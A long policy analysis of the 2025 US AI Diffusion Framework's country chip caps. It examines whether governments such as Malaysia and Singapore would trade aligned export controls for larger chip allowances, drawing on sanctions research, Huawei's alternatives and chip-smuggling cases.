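According to the fact sheet, governments that signed arrangements aligning their "export control, clean energy, and technology security efforts" with the United States could double their caps. The regulatory text is much less specific about what those governments must do. It provides that allocations "may be increased up to 100%" based on government-to-government assurances, but it doesn't list any laws that the partner must pass, mention clean energy in connection with the cap, or set a deadline or a procedure for applying.

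According to Covington, the partner had to assure the US government that it would protect advanced chips in a way consistent with US national security interests. If the US government found the commitment appropriate, BIS would add the country to a published list and could raise its cap. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) describes the required commitment in nearly the same words. In both accounts, the United States alone decided whether the commitment was good enough and how much to raise the cap, up to 100 percent.

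This left a willing government to guess at much of what BIS wanted. Malaysia, for example, could not have learned from the text whether requiring permits for onward shipments would be enough, or whether it also had to control chip rentals to Chinese customers. BIS had good reason to leave room for negotiation, since common requirements might have been too weak for Singapore and too strict for Indonesia. But it could have published minimum requirements and negotiated the rest. Its rules for companies were specific enough to prohibit windows in the core areas of their server rooms.

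The guidelines for company approvals contained a second and possibly larger incentive for governments. Their twelfth paragraph allowed a company based in the middle group to qualify for national approval only if its government had a government-to-government arrangement with the United States. The main text on applications was milder, providing that such assurances "may be sought" from the country where the company wanted to operate. Covington took a position between the two, advising that BIS would in some cases withhold national approval until an assurance was in place. BIS never had to decide in practice whether an assurance was required.

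Under the same paragraph, if either government rescinded the arrangement, BIS could revoke national approvals and, "as appropriate", the right of companies with universal approval to operate in that country. This made it risky for a government to sign and then change course. A government that never signed didn't face this risk, though BIS could still restrict its access to chips by amending the rule.

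### How much a signature would have added

The value of doubling a country's chip cap depends on how many chips its unapproved companies want beyond those they can get through the small-order exception. If that demand is *D* and the original cap is *K*, doubling the cap has no value unless *D* exceeds *K*, in which case it lets the companies buy *D* − *K* more chips, up to a maximum of *K*.

Suppose companies in a small country want 10,000 H100s by the end of 2027, not counting any that fall under the small-order exception. The original cap would cover that demand five times over, and doubling it would only let the country buy another 50,000 chips that nobody there wanted. Its government might still sign for diplomatic reasons, or as insurance against faster growth, but the extra allowance itself would give it no reason to pass a difficult law.

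Malaysia, with its fast-growing data centre industry, would have been a different case. Suppose demand there comes to 400,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. Three American cloud companies with universal approval each want 70,000, a Malaysian company that meets the conditions for national approval wants 120,000, and other buyers want 70,000 beyond their small orders. These figures are invented but plausible, since Megaspeed alone imported more chips than the Malaysian company wants in this example.

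If the Malaysian company can get national approval without a government arrangement, only the last 70,000 chips count against the cap. Malaysia then receives 380,000 chips if its government refuses to sign and 400,000 if it signs, a gain of 20,000. If BIS enforces the twelfth paragraph strictly, the company has to compete with the other buyers for the 50,000 chips under the original cap. Malaysia then receives 260,000 chips without a signature and 400,000 with one, a gain of 140,000.

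| Malaysia in the example (H100-equivalents) | Without a signature | With a signature | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| National approval needs no arrangement | 380,000 | 400,000 | 20,000 |
| National approval needs an arrangement | 260,000 | 400,000 | 140,000 |

The reward for signing is therefore seven times as large on one reading of the rule as on the other. India could have had even more at stake, because it has several big domestic groups that might build data centres, and each approved company would have had its own allocation of up to 320,000 H100-equivalents. For a large country, the doubled cap was probably the less valuable part of the offer. Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired, but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs* describes the doubling as something that companies could obtain, which suggests that readers could easily confuse the country cap with the company allocations.

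An agreement with a country like Malaysia might have carried little risk for the United States. If Malaysia's whole allowance doubled, its government would have to cut the rate of diversion by more than half to reduce the number of chips diverted. But in the example, most chips arrive with or without an agreement. If companies can get national approval without one, the agreement raises the total by only 20,000 chips, and cutting the rate by just over 5 percent would be enough, provided that the cut applied to all 400,000 chips. That is optimistic, since the approved companies already face strict checks and the partner's new law might add little to them. If those companies divert no chips, the relevant increase is from 50,000 chips to 70,000, and the rate has to fall by about 29 percent, which is still less than half.

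But the features that made the bargain easy for Washington to offer also gave the partner less reason to accept it. American cloud companies could build in Malaysia whether or not its government signed, and hundreds of small buyers could go on importing chips. BIS had good commercial reasons for allowing both, but as a result a government could refuse to align its controls and still see most of its data centres built.

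### No route into the favoured group

A government that did everything Washington asked would have stayed in the middle group. The regulations listed favoured countries and countries with a raised cap separately, and set out no test or procedure for moving from the raised-cap list to the favoured one. Poland could have matched Germany's export controls and still faced a cap, while Germany faced none. If Gibson Dunn was right that countries were in the middle group because their controls were weaker, this is a serious flaw in the design.

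BIS could have moved a country at any time by amending the list, and that prospect might have served as an unwritten reward. But ministers who have to explain to a parliament what a new law will bring cannot easily cite an unwritten reward. The omission may also have been deliberate. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) quotes National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan as saying that the rule "ensures frontier AI training infrastructure remains in the United States and closely allied countries". If the rule was meant to concentrate the largest clusters among a few allies as well as to stop diversion, admitting every country with good export controls would have defeated the first aim. In effect, the framework asked partners to help stop diversion while limiting them for a reason that their help could not remove.

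Several critics thought the grouping would backfire. Daniel Castro of ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, warned (2025) that pressing countries to choose between the United States and China could alienate key partners and strengthen China's position. The Diplomat described a two-tiered world order in which a small group would dominate the rest, and expected it to fail. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* called the rule possibly the most ambitious exercise of technological statecraft in modern history and said it had turned simple restrictions on China and a few other countries into a sweeping set of interventions. When BIS withdrew the framework under a new administration, it repeated the partners' complaint, arguing that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

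Industry was divided. Ned Finkle, who ran government affairs at Nvidia, called the rule a "200+ page regulatory morass" that would undermine American leadership, according to Breaking Defense (2025), which noted that the published file ran to 168 pages. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the AI developer Anthropic called the framework essential to competing with China and curbing smuggling, and asked the new administration to strengthen it. Both positions fit the companies' commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to the countries that BIS had capped, while Anthropic needs large numbers of chips and competes with Chinese developers.

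Two think tanks supported the rule, one with reservations. CNAS's *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025) endorsed the rule's security aims and judged that it could help preserve American leadership, despite its risks. IAPS's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework* argued that controlling computing power was the most promising way to steer advanced AI toward the United States and its partners, because every major AI company was short of it.

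The officials behind the rule defended it on similar grounds. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, argued that the United States and its allies had an extraordinary advantage in computing power and "should be careful where we send this" (The National, 2025). When asked whether the rule would push China to replace American technology faster, Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, replied, "They're doing what they want to do" (The National, *US Commerce official defends Biden's AI diffusion rules after Nvidia criticisms*, 2025). His answer is persuasive about China, which was already building its own chip industry, but it doesn't address the worry that India or Malaysia, whose governments had not made that choice, might look for another supplier if they resented the cap.

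### Abandoned before companies had to comply

The framework took effect on 13 January 2025, but BIS gave exporters until 15 May to comply so that they could study it and comment (BIS, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). Compliance with some of the security conditions for data centres was not due until January 2026. BIS received 67 public comments (BIS, 2025). On 13 May it announced that it would rescind the rule (BIS, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). It told its enforcement officials not to apply the new requirements and left the formal repeal to a later notice, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

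There is no public record of any government signing an agreement under the framework in those four months. The regulations included a list of countries that had given assurances, which was empty when BIS published it in January. A government might have made a private promise, but it could not have received a higher cap unless BIS added its country to the list.

Governments had little time to act on the offer and good reason to wait, so it would be a mistake to conclude that they found it unattractive. They had four months to negotiate and pass export controls, and the administration that made the offer left office after the first week. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who had worked on AI policy, told Breaking Defense in January that it was very difficult to say which way Donald Trump would go. Gibson Dunn expected much of the framework to survive and advised companies to prepare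 for it. But a government that gave an assurance in March might have earned a higher cap under a rule that no longer existed in June.

The cap had also not had time to hurt anyone, because BIS counted only chips licensed from 2025 onward and exporters to many middle-group countries did not yet need the new licences. A country that expected to reach its limit in 2026 or 2027 lost nothing by postponing its decision. Even an attractive offer would very probably have produced no signatures by May 2025, so the lack of signatures is only weak evidence that the offer was unattractive.

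The framework's short life gives its supporters little evidence either. No partner changed its law to earn a higher cap, so researchers cannot compare diversion before and after such a change. BIS also never had to refuse a licence because a friendly country had reached its cap, which would have tested whether Washington was willing to enforce the limit against a government whose help it wanted.

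## Why a partner government would accept or refuse

A government offered chips in return for export controls has to judge whether the chips are worth more than what it would lose by adopting the controls. Events since the caps of January 2025 provide evidence on most parts of that judgement, though seldom a clear yes or no.

### The partner's calculation

Accepting makes sense for the partner if

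*p* × *V* > *E* + *L* + *R* + *S*.

*V* is the value of the extra chips to the partner country. It equals the profits, tax revenue and better services the chips bring, minus their price and what the country could obtain if it refused (its outside option). Chips that nobody in the country wants add nothing. *V* is the partner's own estimate, and Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warn that other governments may not share Silicon Valley's view of how much AI matters.

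*p* is the chance that the chips arrive because of the agreement. Washington might delay the licences or withdraw the offer. It might also drop its conditions and sell to everyone, in which case the partner would have got its chips without signing.

The right-hand side holds the costs. *E* is the cost of enforcement, including inspectors, customs officers and delays for honest traders. *L* is the profit local companies lose when Chinese customers leave. *R* is the damage Chinese retaliation would do, multiplied by its probability. *S*, for sovereignty, is the harm from lost autonomy, because voters may resent a trade policy written in Washington and one concession may invite another request.

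In an example with illustrative numbers, the United States offers a country 50,000 extra H100-equivalents. Local buyers want 40,000 of the chips, and each would bring the country $10,000 more over its working life than the best alternative, so *V* is $400 million. If the chance of delivery is 70 percent, the offer is worth $280 million. Enforcement would cost $30 million, and lost Chinese business would cost $100 million. A 5 percent chance of retaliation that would do $1 billion of damage adds $50 million, and the government values the autonomy it would lose at $60 million. The costs total $240 million, so the government signs, but a modest change in any of several numbers would reverse the decision.

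| Illustrative case | *p* × *V* ($ million) | Costs ($ million) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 280 | 240 | Accept |
| Chance of delivery falls to 50 percent | 200 | 240 | Refuse |
| Buyers want only 10,000 extra chips | 70 | 240 | Refuse |
| A better alternative cuts the gain per chip to $8,000 | 224 | 240 | Refuse |
| Chance of retaliation rises to 10 percent | 280 | 290 | Refuse |

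No finance ministry would trust a dollar estimate of what autonomy is worth. The arithmetic is still useful because it shows that doubt about whether the chips will be delivered reduces only the expected benefit. The partner has to hire inspectors and turn away Chinese customers whether or not the chips arrive.

### When the offer has force

A higher chip allowance is valuable to a partner government only if its country wants more chips than the current limit allows. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy judged that the 2025 cap would have covered much of the commercial demand in most countries, but that India would probably have reached it quickly. To accept a deal, the partner must also have poor alternatives and believe that Washington will keep its side of the agreement.

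An offer that meets all of these conditions is still wasted if the partner government would have passed the same controls anyway. That government will gladly sign, but the United States will gain no additional controls. Malaysia reportedly introduced its permit rule of July 2025 to protect its reputation, so offering chips in exchange for that rule would have produced no new enforcement. The offer changes policy only where the controls alone would leave the partner worse off on balance, but by less than *p* × *V*. Washington can't easily tell which governments are in that range, and a government that expects an offer has a reason to postpone controls it already wants.

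A chip allowance gives the United States leverage only if it has already restricted access to chips. After Washington abandoned the caps in May 2025, most buyers in Malaysia and Singapore could import advanced chips without a licence until November 2026, so it had no allowance to offer their governments. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned in May 2025 that the United States would lose its leverage over undecided countries if it lifted all restrictions on countries outside the arms-embargoed group.

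The United States can make signing more valuable by first restricting chips that the partner could already buy. Suppose it withholds 20,000 chips that the country in the example wants and used to buy freely, then offers them back along with the original 40,000. Signing now makes a difference of 60,000 chips, and *p* × *V* rises from $280 million to $420 million. But a country that signs ends up with no more chips than it would have had under the original offer.

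India and Israel complained about their exclusion from the favoured group in 2025. Someone in the industry told the Carnegie Endowment that national caps could become a "trustometer", a public measure of how far Washington trusts each country. In *Global Compute and National Security*, a CNAS report, Egan (2025) warned that relying too much on restriction could alienate allies and encourage rival supply chains, and noted that even close allies were calling for computing power from outside the United States. In the example, the government would refuse only if resentment added more than $180 million to the costs. Resentment can also lower the value of later offers, because a government that distrusts its supplier has more reason to pay for an alternative.

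### What research on sanctions predicts

Lisa Martin studied how a state that leads a sanctions campaign gets others to join, a problem close to Washington's. In *Coercive cooperation* (1992), she concluded that success depends on credible commitments, supported by international institutions and by the leader's willingness to bear heavy costs itself. The leader offers side payments or makes threats, and other states have to decide whether to believe them. In *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions* (1993), Martin argued that expensive sanctions and formal institutions make a promise more believable because the leader would suffer politically for breaking it. In 99 cases since 1945, costly measures coincided with high levels of cooperation. This is a correlation, and the data include only sanctions that some state imposed. If Martin is right, Malaysia will be more willing to turn away Chinese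 customers when the United States visibly gives up some of its own sales to China.

Daniel Drezner argued in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) that economic threats work better on friends than on enemies. He reasoned that a government under pressure considers whether giving way now will weaken it in later disputes, and that it expects many disputes with an adversary but few with an ally. Iraq lost about half its pre-war national product to sanctions after invading Kuwait and still would not withdraw. Israel, under much milder pressure, agreed in 1992 to freeze new settlements in return for $10 billion in American loan guarantees. Drezner expected a friendly target to make large concessions if deadlock would hurt it far more than it would hurt the state applying the pressure. If the gap was small, he expected that state not to attempt coercion.

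That would make Singapore a promising partner, since losing Nvidia's chips would hurt its economy far more than losing Singapore's orders would hurt the American economy. The gap is probably narrower with India, whose market American companies badly want. Drezner's theory concerns threats rather than gifts, but an offer to lift a restriction has elements of both. The theory also suggests a limit to how often Washington can use this method, because a friendly government that faces a new demand every year will start to expect conflict and bargain more like an adversary.

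A partner government may find it easier to sign an agreement than to enforce it. Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, found that sanctions coalitions tend to fail at enforcement rather than bargaining. Governments agree to join and then backslide, unless an international organisation helps them resist pressure at home. A Malaysian data centre owner with empty halls would be an obvious source of such pressure. Drezner also found that sanctions with more international cooperation were no more successful than others, but this result does not apply well to chip controls because he measured success by the target's concessions. Chip controls can succeed without concessions from China if they keep the chips out, and each transit country that enforces them closes a route, even if smugglers later find another.

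Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's theory of weaponized interdependence explains why the United States has bargaining power. A state at the centre of a network can cut others off (the chokepoint effect) or learn what they are doing (the panopticon effect). American chip designers give Washington some of both, since it can stop their sales and demand their records. The theory implies that partners will mostly comply at first because leaving the network is expensive, but that they will also see how exposed they are. Drezner (2026), in *Network and Structural Power*, cites Russia's gas pipelines as a warning. European buyers who had seemed dependent on them moved away within about a year of the invasion of Ukraine, at some cost to themselves.

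Farrell and Newman have since warned that allies no longer believe in American self-restraint, though high switching costs make them slow to leave. Drezner adds that the United States now uses economic coercion more often than before but wins concessions at about the same rate, probably because it asks for more. This suggests that Washington may find chip agreements easier to obtain now than in five years, particularly if it threatens its partners in the meantime.

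### Huawei's chips

How soon partners could leave depends largely on Huawei. In late 2024 the Carnegie Endowment thought China unlikely to export many AI chips because it could not make enough for itself. That was still broadly true in September 2026. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said the company could not meet demand in China and had no plan for full expansion abroad (Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Huawei supplies limited volumes to some countries where demand is particularly strong (Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*), but Xu did not say which countries or how many chips.

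Huawei has few known foreign AI projects. In 2026 Malaysia was leaning towards its Ascend 910C chips for a state computing project worth 2 billion ringgit ($494 million), according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*. If Malaysia chose them, it would be the first foreign government known to have officially picked Chinese AI chips over American ones. Huawei was also competing to build a data centre for the Egyptian government. In Latin America it was only considering selling Ascend chips, according to Patrick (2026), *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*. The Malaysian project would be politically important but small. Megaspeed alone had imported Nvidia hardware worth about nine times as much.

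Huawei's production plans show what a larger offer would take. The company aimed to make about 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, a target that Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) expected to fall short of demand from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Each chip performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 1,000 × 8 = 8,000, half that of an H100. To match the 50,000 H100-equivalents that a fully doubled cap would have added for one country, Huawei would have to export

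50,000 × 15,830 ÷ 8,000 ≈ 99,000 chips,

or 13 percent of the year's target. It could do that for one or two governments that Beijing particularly wanted to win over, but not for dozens.

Huawei's chips would also be expensive. In September 2026, Huawei raised the indicated price of its newer 950DT to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), Reuters reported. The 950DT has the same TPP as the 950PR, so an H100's worth of computing power would cost almost $74,000 at that price. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek still largely train their models on Nvidia's chips and use domestic chips more for running them, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*. A foreign government that mainly wants to run existing models would therefore lose less by choosing Huawei than one that wants to train its own.

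The gap may narrow soon. Huawei plans to release the 960DT in early 2027 with twice the 950DT's speed on 8-bit numbers. On the measure BIS uses, it would be about as fast as Nvidia's H200, and it would have twice the memory. Tom's Hardware puts it at half the H200's speed, but appears to use Nvidia's advertised rate for the H200, which is double the one BIS counts. Nvidia's newest chips will be well ahead by then, but a ministry that wants to run a chatbot for public services may not need them.

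Even a weak alternative can be useful in bargaining. When Huawei pursued the Egyptian contract, the Trump administration began working on a counterbid, so Egypt got American attention without having to buy any Chinese chips. A partner government may therefore have good reason to talk to Huawei in public while it negotiates with the United States, and American officials will find it hard to tell whether it really intends to buy from Huawei.

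### Renting from American companies

If their government refuses an agreement, the best alternative for many users is an American cloud company. A bank in Kuala Lumpur that needs computing power can rent it, and may not care who owns the chips. Malaysia would largely keep this option without signing anything, as under the 2025 caps. Even the November 2026 licence rule exempts shipments to companies headquartered in the United States if they meet reporting requirements, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*.

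Rental is a poorer substitute for ownership when a government wants control. The Malaysian project is meant to give the country more control over national data, and a server owned by an American company would do little for that. The Carnegie Endowment similarly suggested in 2024 that China might win customers by building data centres in countries that the United States served only from a distance. Rental also does little for domestic companies that want to own the business.

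Those companies have a lot at stake. Malaysia has recorded 385.7 billion ringgit (about $95 billion) of data centre investment since 2021, and Thailand had attracted around $22.6 billion by February 2026. The day after BIS announced its November rule, shares in MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, two Malaysian companies exposed to the data centre boom, each fell by nearly 20 percent. YTL Power, a partner of Nvidia, lost almost 10 percent. Investors had reason to sell because the rule threatened both the supply of chips and the supply of Chinese customers. *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*, by Okun and Viterale, quotes Greg Poling of CSIS summing up Washington's message to buyers of high-end American chips as "then you can't have Chinese customers, period". An alignment agreement would ease the threat to chip supply but might make the loss of Chinese customers permanent.

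### What China might do

Beijing has punished foreign companies for their governments' decisions before. Okun and Viterale, two consultants in Singapore, recall that South Korean companies suffered after Seoul installed an American missile defence system, Australian ones after Canberra questioned the origins of COVID-19, and Japanese ones after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi spoke about Taiwan. None of these disputes concerned chips, so they are better evidence of China's willingness to retaliate than of how likely it is to do so over an export control.

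In May 2025, China's commerce ministry warned that companies implementing American restrictions on Huawei's chips could violate China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. The Trump administration warned the same year that using Huawei's Ascend 910C could breach US export rules. A data centre owner in Johor might break American rules by using a Huawei chip, and Chinese law by refusing one because of those rules. If Malaysia enacted the restriction itself, the owner could at least argue that it was obeying its own country's law. That would shift some of the risk from the company to the Malaysian government.

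China directed its anger over the November 2026 rule at Washington. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)), and the foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion. Neither statement, as reported, named a partner government as a target. Malaysia and Singapore could take only limited reassurance from this, because the United States had imposed the rule on them. A government that volunteered for similar controls in exchange for chips would find it harder to tell Beijing that it had no choice.

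Chinese retaliation could do severe damage, because China has a near-monopoly on processing rare earths and dominates the supply of magnets, batteries and many drug ingredients. Drezner attributes the Trump administration's retreat in its 2025 trade war with China to that dominance, and a smaller economy would have less room to resist. But Beijing also has reasons for restraint, since Chinese companies rent computing power in Southeast Asia and punishing a host country could push it closer to the United States. For most partners, the probability of retaliation over chip controls is likely low, but in the illustrative example, raising it from 5 to 10 percent turned acceptance into refusal.

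### Whether Washington will deliver

A partner may have to make concessions long before it receives anything in return. The Emirati technology company G42 had reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese firms and removed its Huawei equipment while its partner Microsoft was still waiting for American licences. Emirati sources told the Carnegie Endowment that the Chinese government cited the delays as proof that the United States was arrogant and unreliable.

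American policy has also changed direction repeatedly. The caps of January 2025 lasted only until May. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China, and BIS wrote that into a rule in January 2026. In November 2026 it tightened controls again, on chips bound for Southeast Asia and on rental by Chinese companies. A partner weighing a three-year promise of chips has reason to expect at least one more reversal before the last delivery.

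Of these changes, the January 2026 rule makes it most awkward for the United States to ask other governments to deny chips to China, because it permits such large exports. Exporters must certify that the total computing power they send to China and Macau is less than half of what they ship to US customers (Mondaq, 2026). If US customers had received a million H200s, exporters could apply to send almost 500,000 to China. That would be nearly ten times the cap BIS had set a year earlier for a friendly country such as Malaysia.

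Critics can argue that this undermines the request. A Malaysian company would have to turn away Chinese business that Nvidia was free to pursue, while the US Treasury would collect a 25 percent tariff on the chips as they pass through the United States. Blocking a smuggled H200 also matters less if the same buyer can get one legally. Martin's work strengthens the objection. She argues that other states believe a leader when it bears heavy costs for its own policy, and here the United States had arranged to take a share of the sales.

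Defenders of the rule can reasonably reply that it covers an older class of chip, and that the United States still refuses to sell China the newer Blackwell chips, which is a considerable sacrifice. Licensed sales also come with conditions that smugglers ignore. An American laboratory must test the chips, and the exporter must certify that the sale will not delay deliveries to American customers. The buyer must have procedures to keep out forbidden remote users, and the applicant must identify any remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places. Officials remain likely to refuse sales connected with military or intelligence work. On this view, Washington is asking its partners to stop unlicensed trade, which it doesn't allow either.

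The rule has also led to fewer chip sales to China than its limits allow. Months after it came into force, Jensen Huang confirmed that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI chips had fallen to zero. But this is weak evidence of American restraint if the reason was Chinese reluctance to buy, and Mondaq had noted in January that Chinese demand for American chips was uncertain.

The reply justifies controls on the newest chips but does much less to make the promise credible. A Malaysian minister can accept that a smuggled B200 is different from a licensed H200 and still wonder whether Washington will license the B200 next year, after Malaysia has driven its Chinese customers away. Chinese companies that can buy H200s at home have less need to rent computing power in Johor, so the rule may even have reduced what Malaysia would give up by signing. But this helps Washington's case only if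 the minister believes the policy will last.

The United States could make its promise safer for a partner to accept. It could agree that the partner may relax its controls on any class of chip that Washington itself licenses for China, so that no Malaysian company would have to refuse a sale that Nvidia was allowed to make. It could also release the chips in instalments as the partner puts its controls into effect, which would limit what either side lost if the other defaulted. Instalments would not fully protect the partner, however, because Chinese customers who leave in the first year may not return if Washington misses its second delivery.

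## What a partner must put into law, and how it can be checked

In January 2025, BIS offered larger caps to governments that aligned their export controls, but it never listed the laws they had to pass. When a member of Singapore's parliament asked the following month what changes the US wanted before it would improve the country's status under the framework, the Ministry of Trade and Industry replied that US officials had communicated no specific requirements (*Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls*, 2025). Smuggling cases and gaps in partners' existing laws show fairly clearly what a list of requirements would have to include.

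### The parts of an aligned regime

A partner needs seven things, and smugglers can exploit the absence of any one of them.

| Part | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| A control list that names AI chips | Customs officers have no clear ground for stopping a shipment, even if the exporter declares it honestly |
| Power to control unlisted items by end use | Dealers can supply a forbidden project with chips that fall just below the thresholds |
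| Controls on re-export, transit and transfers inside the country | Chips can pass through a free zone, or through a chain of local buyers, before they leave |
| Customer checks by data centres | Companies that cannot buy the chips rent them |
| Penalties | Smugglers can treat a fine as a business expense |
| Investigators | Nobody tests whether declarations are true |
| Information sharing | One government knows who bought the chips and the other knows where they went |

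Malaysia had no control list that covered AI servers until July 2025. In June, its trade ministry had confirmed that the servers were not controlled items under the Strategic Trade Act, the country's main export control law, and that local data centres could make their own leasing decisions (The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips* (2026)). A company that sent Nvidia servers from Johor to Shenzhen that month would probably have broken American law, but Malaysian customs would have had little reason to stop it.

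A control list also needs to be paired with an end-use power, because any threshold leaves some chips just below it. A chip with a TPP of 1,500 falls below both thresholds in the strictest part of 3A090, yet eleven such chips match the capacity of an H100 on paper. An end-use power lets officials block a shipment of those eleven chips if they learn that the buyer is building a military supercomputer.

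Transfers inside a country are easy to overlook because nothing crosses a border. If only exports need a permit, an importer with a clean record can sell its chips to a shell company in the same country, which can smuggle them out and then dissolve. The Business Times' *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls* explains that under the US rule of November 2026, a Singaporean buyer needs a BIS licence to resell controlled products even within Singapore. But Singapore's inspectors cannot punish a company for lacking that licence unless Singapore has a matching rule.

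### What allied governments can already do

*Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a March 2025 CSIS study by Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston, compared allied export control laws with those of the United States. Every ally surveyed could put AI chips on a control list, but few had much authority beyond that. Most could control unlisted items only if the items might contribute to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. Chips sold to a Chinese cloud company that trains language models would not easily meet either condition.

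In the table, the first five entries describe the law as it stood in March 2025.

| System | How AI chips can come under control | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | A common list drawn from multilateral agreements; member states may add items | No EU body licenses exports, investigates or prosecutes |
| Germany | A national list alongside the EU's | No blacklist of foreign buyers outside sanctions |
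| Japan | A national list under a 1949 law | The blacklist and end-use power cover mainly weapons of mass destruction |
| South Korea | Since August 2024, a list that can include items agreed by a smaller group of countries | The government had not yet used the new power for advanced chip technology |
| Taiwan | Several national lists and a blacklist of companies | China counts as a restricted destination only for 12 categories of chipmaking equipment |
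| Singapore | A list that follows multilateral agreements | No duty to enforce another country's unilateral controls |
| Malaysia | A 2025 directive on unlisted items | The directive depends on a clause about weapons of mass destruction |

The European Union is the hardest of these to bargain with as a unit. It can oblige member states to require licences for listed goods, but a member state may still approve every application. Most dual-use goods also move between member states without a licence, so a chip that Germany would not license for export might leave through a member state that grants licences more readily. German officials told CSIS (2025) that they see their controls as applying in principle to all countries, and that singling one out requires sanctions. EU sanctions need unanimity among member states. If the United States offered Germany chips in exchange for aligned controls,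 it would therefore get only part of what it wanted.

Allen and Goldston conclude that weak laws only partly explain weak controls, because Japan and the Netherlands restricted chipmaking equipment in 2023 under powers they already had. South Korea's case supports this, since its legislature widened the law in 2024 and the government still held back. An agreement can get quick results from a government that has the legal power but not the will, because a minister can amend a control list without asking parliament. The EU would take longer to fulfil a promise to blacklist Chinese AI companies, because it has no end-user controls outside sanctions.

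Allies also lack anything like the foreign direct product rule. When Japan began to require licences in 2019 for chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed, Japanese firms moved production to subsidiaries in South Korea, according to a World Bank analysis that Allen and Goldston cite. This gap is serious for goods that the partner's own companies make, but it matters less for Nvidia chips because US jurisdiction already applies to them abroad.

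Some governments also restrict technology through laws other than their export control acts. South Korea's act on industrial secrets requires companies to get approval before exporting any of 76 listed technologies, and Taiwan screens its chipmakers' investments in China. A reviewer who judged alignment only by the text of an export control act would miss these measures.

### Singapore's position

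Singapore distinguishes between export controls agreed by many countries and those imposed by one. Its Strategic Goods (Control) Act implements multilateral agreements such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which member states coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods. In a parliamentary reply published by Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025), the foreign minister argued that any of the world's 200 or so countries could issue its own export measures, and that Singapore has no legal obligation to enforce them all.

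This principle is sensible for a trading hub, because China has also given itself power to apply export controls outside its borders, and a government that enforced Washington's unilateral rules would find it harder to refuse Beijing's. But it means American chip controls would need multilateral consensus before Singapore enforced them as such. That consensus is unlikely, because Russia belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement and has blocked important controls on emerging technologies there, according to a European Commission document quoted by CSIS. Singapore could still adopt its own chip control under this principle. Its police would then be enforcing Singaporean law, even if the thresholds matched the American ones.

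Until Singapore does so, its police have to rely on offences that don't depend on American law. They can act against false or misleading documents, incorrect declarations, and exports of strategic goods without a permit, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng*. The government also expects companies to take foreign controls into account. The Ministry of Home Affairs wrote in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that the government does not condone evading them "through fraud or dishonest practices".

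A Singapore case shows how far this approach can reach. Prosecutors allege that Aperia International misled the server makers Dell, Supermicro and Asus. Two other firms, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, then bought 917 servers from Aperia for more than $100 million, in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025 (Fakti, *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*). In November 2026, a man who had held senior posts at both buyers became the fifth person charged. Six companies also face charges. The authorities say the servers went on to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips. Police had seized S$56 million of assets by July (Chua 2026, *Nvidia chips case*).

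An individual faces up to ten years in prison on each charge of acquiring criminal proceeds, and a company faces a fine of S$1 million or twice the proceeds, whichever is higher. If a court treated all the servers as criminal proceeds, the fines could exceed $200 million.

But to prove fraud, prosecutors must show that someone lied, and they usually need the victim's help. Singapore accuses Supermicro of limited cooperation, while Supermicro says it has engaged with every request, according to The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore’s AI chips probe?*. If some of a supplier's staff know where the servers are really going, police may struggle to show that anyone was deceived. A buyer who openly told its supplier that the chips were for China might not commit fraud at all.

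In November 2026, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed a mechanism "where America can do its own enforcement" (quoted in The Straits Times, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). This would help BIS gather evidence, but it would not by itself create a Singaporean offence.

### Malaysia's permit

Malaysia adopted its own export control on 14 July 2025. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that Washington had put increasing pressure on Malaysia over the suspected flow of chips to China, so concern for its reputation may not have been its only motive.

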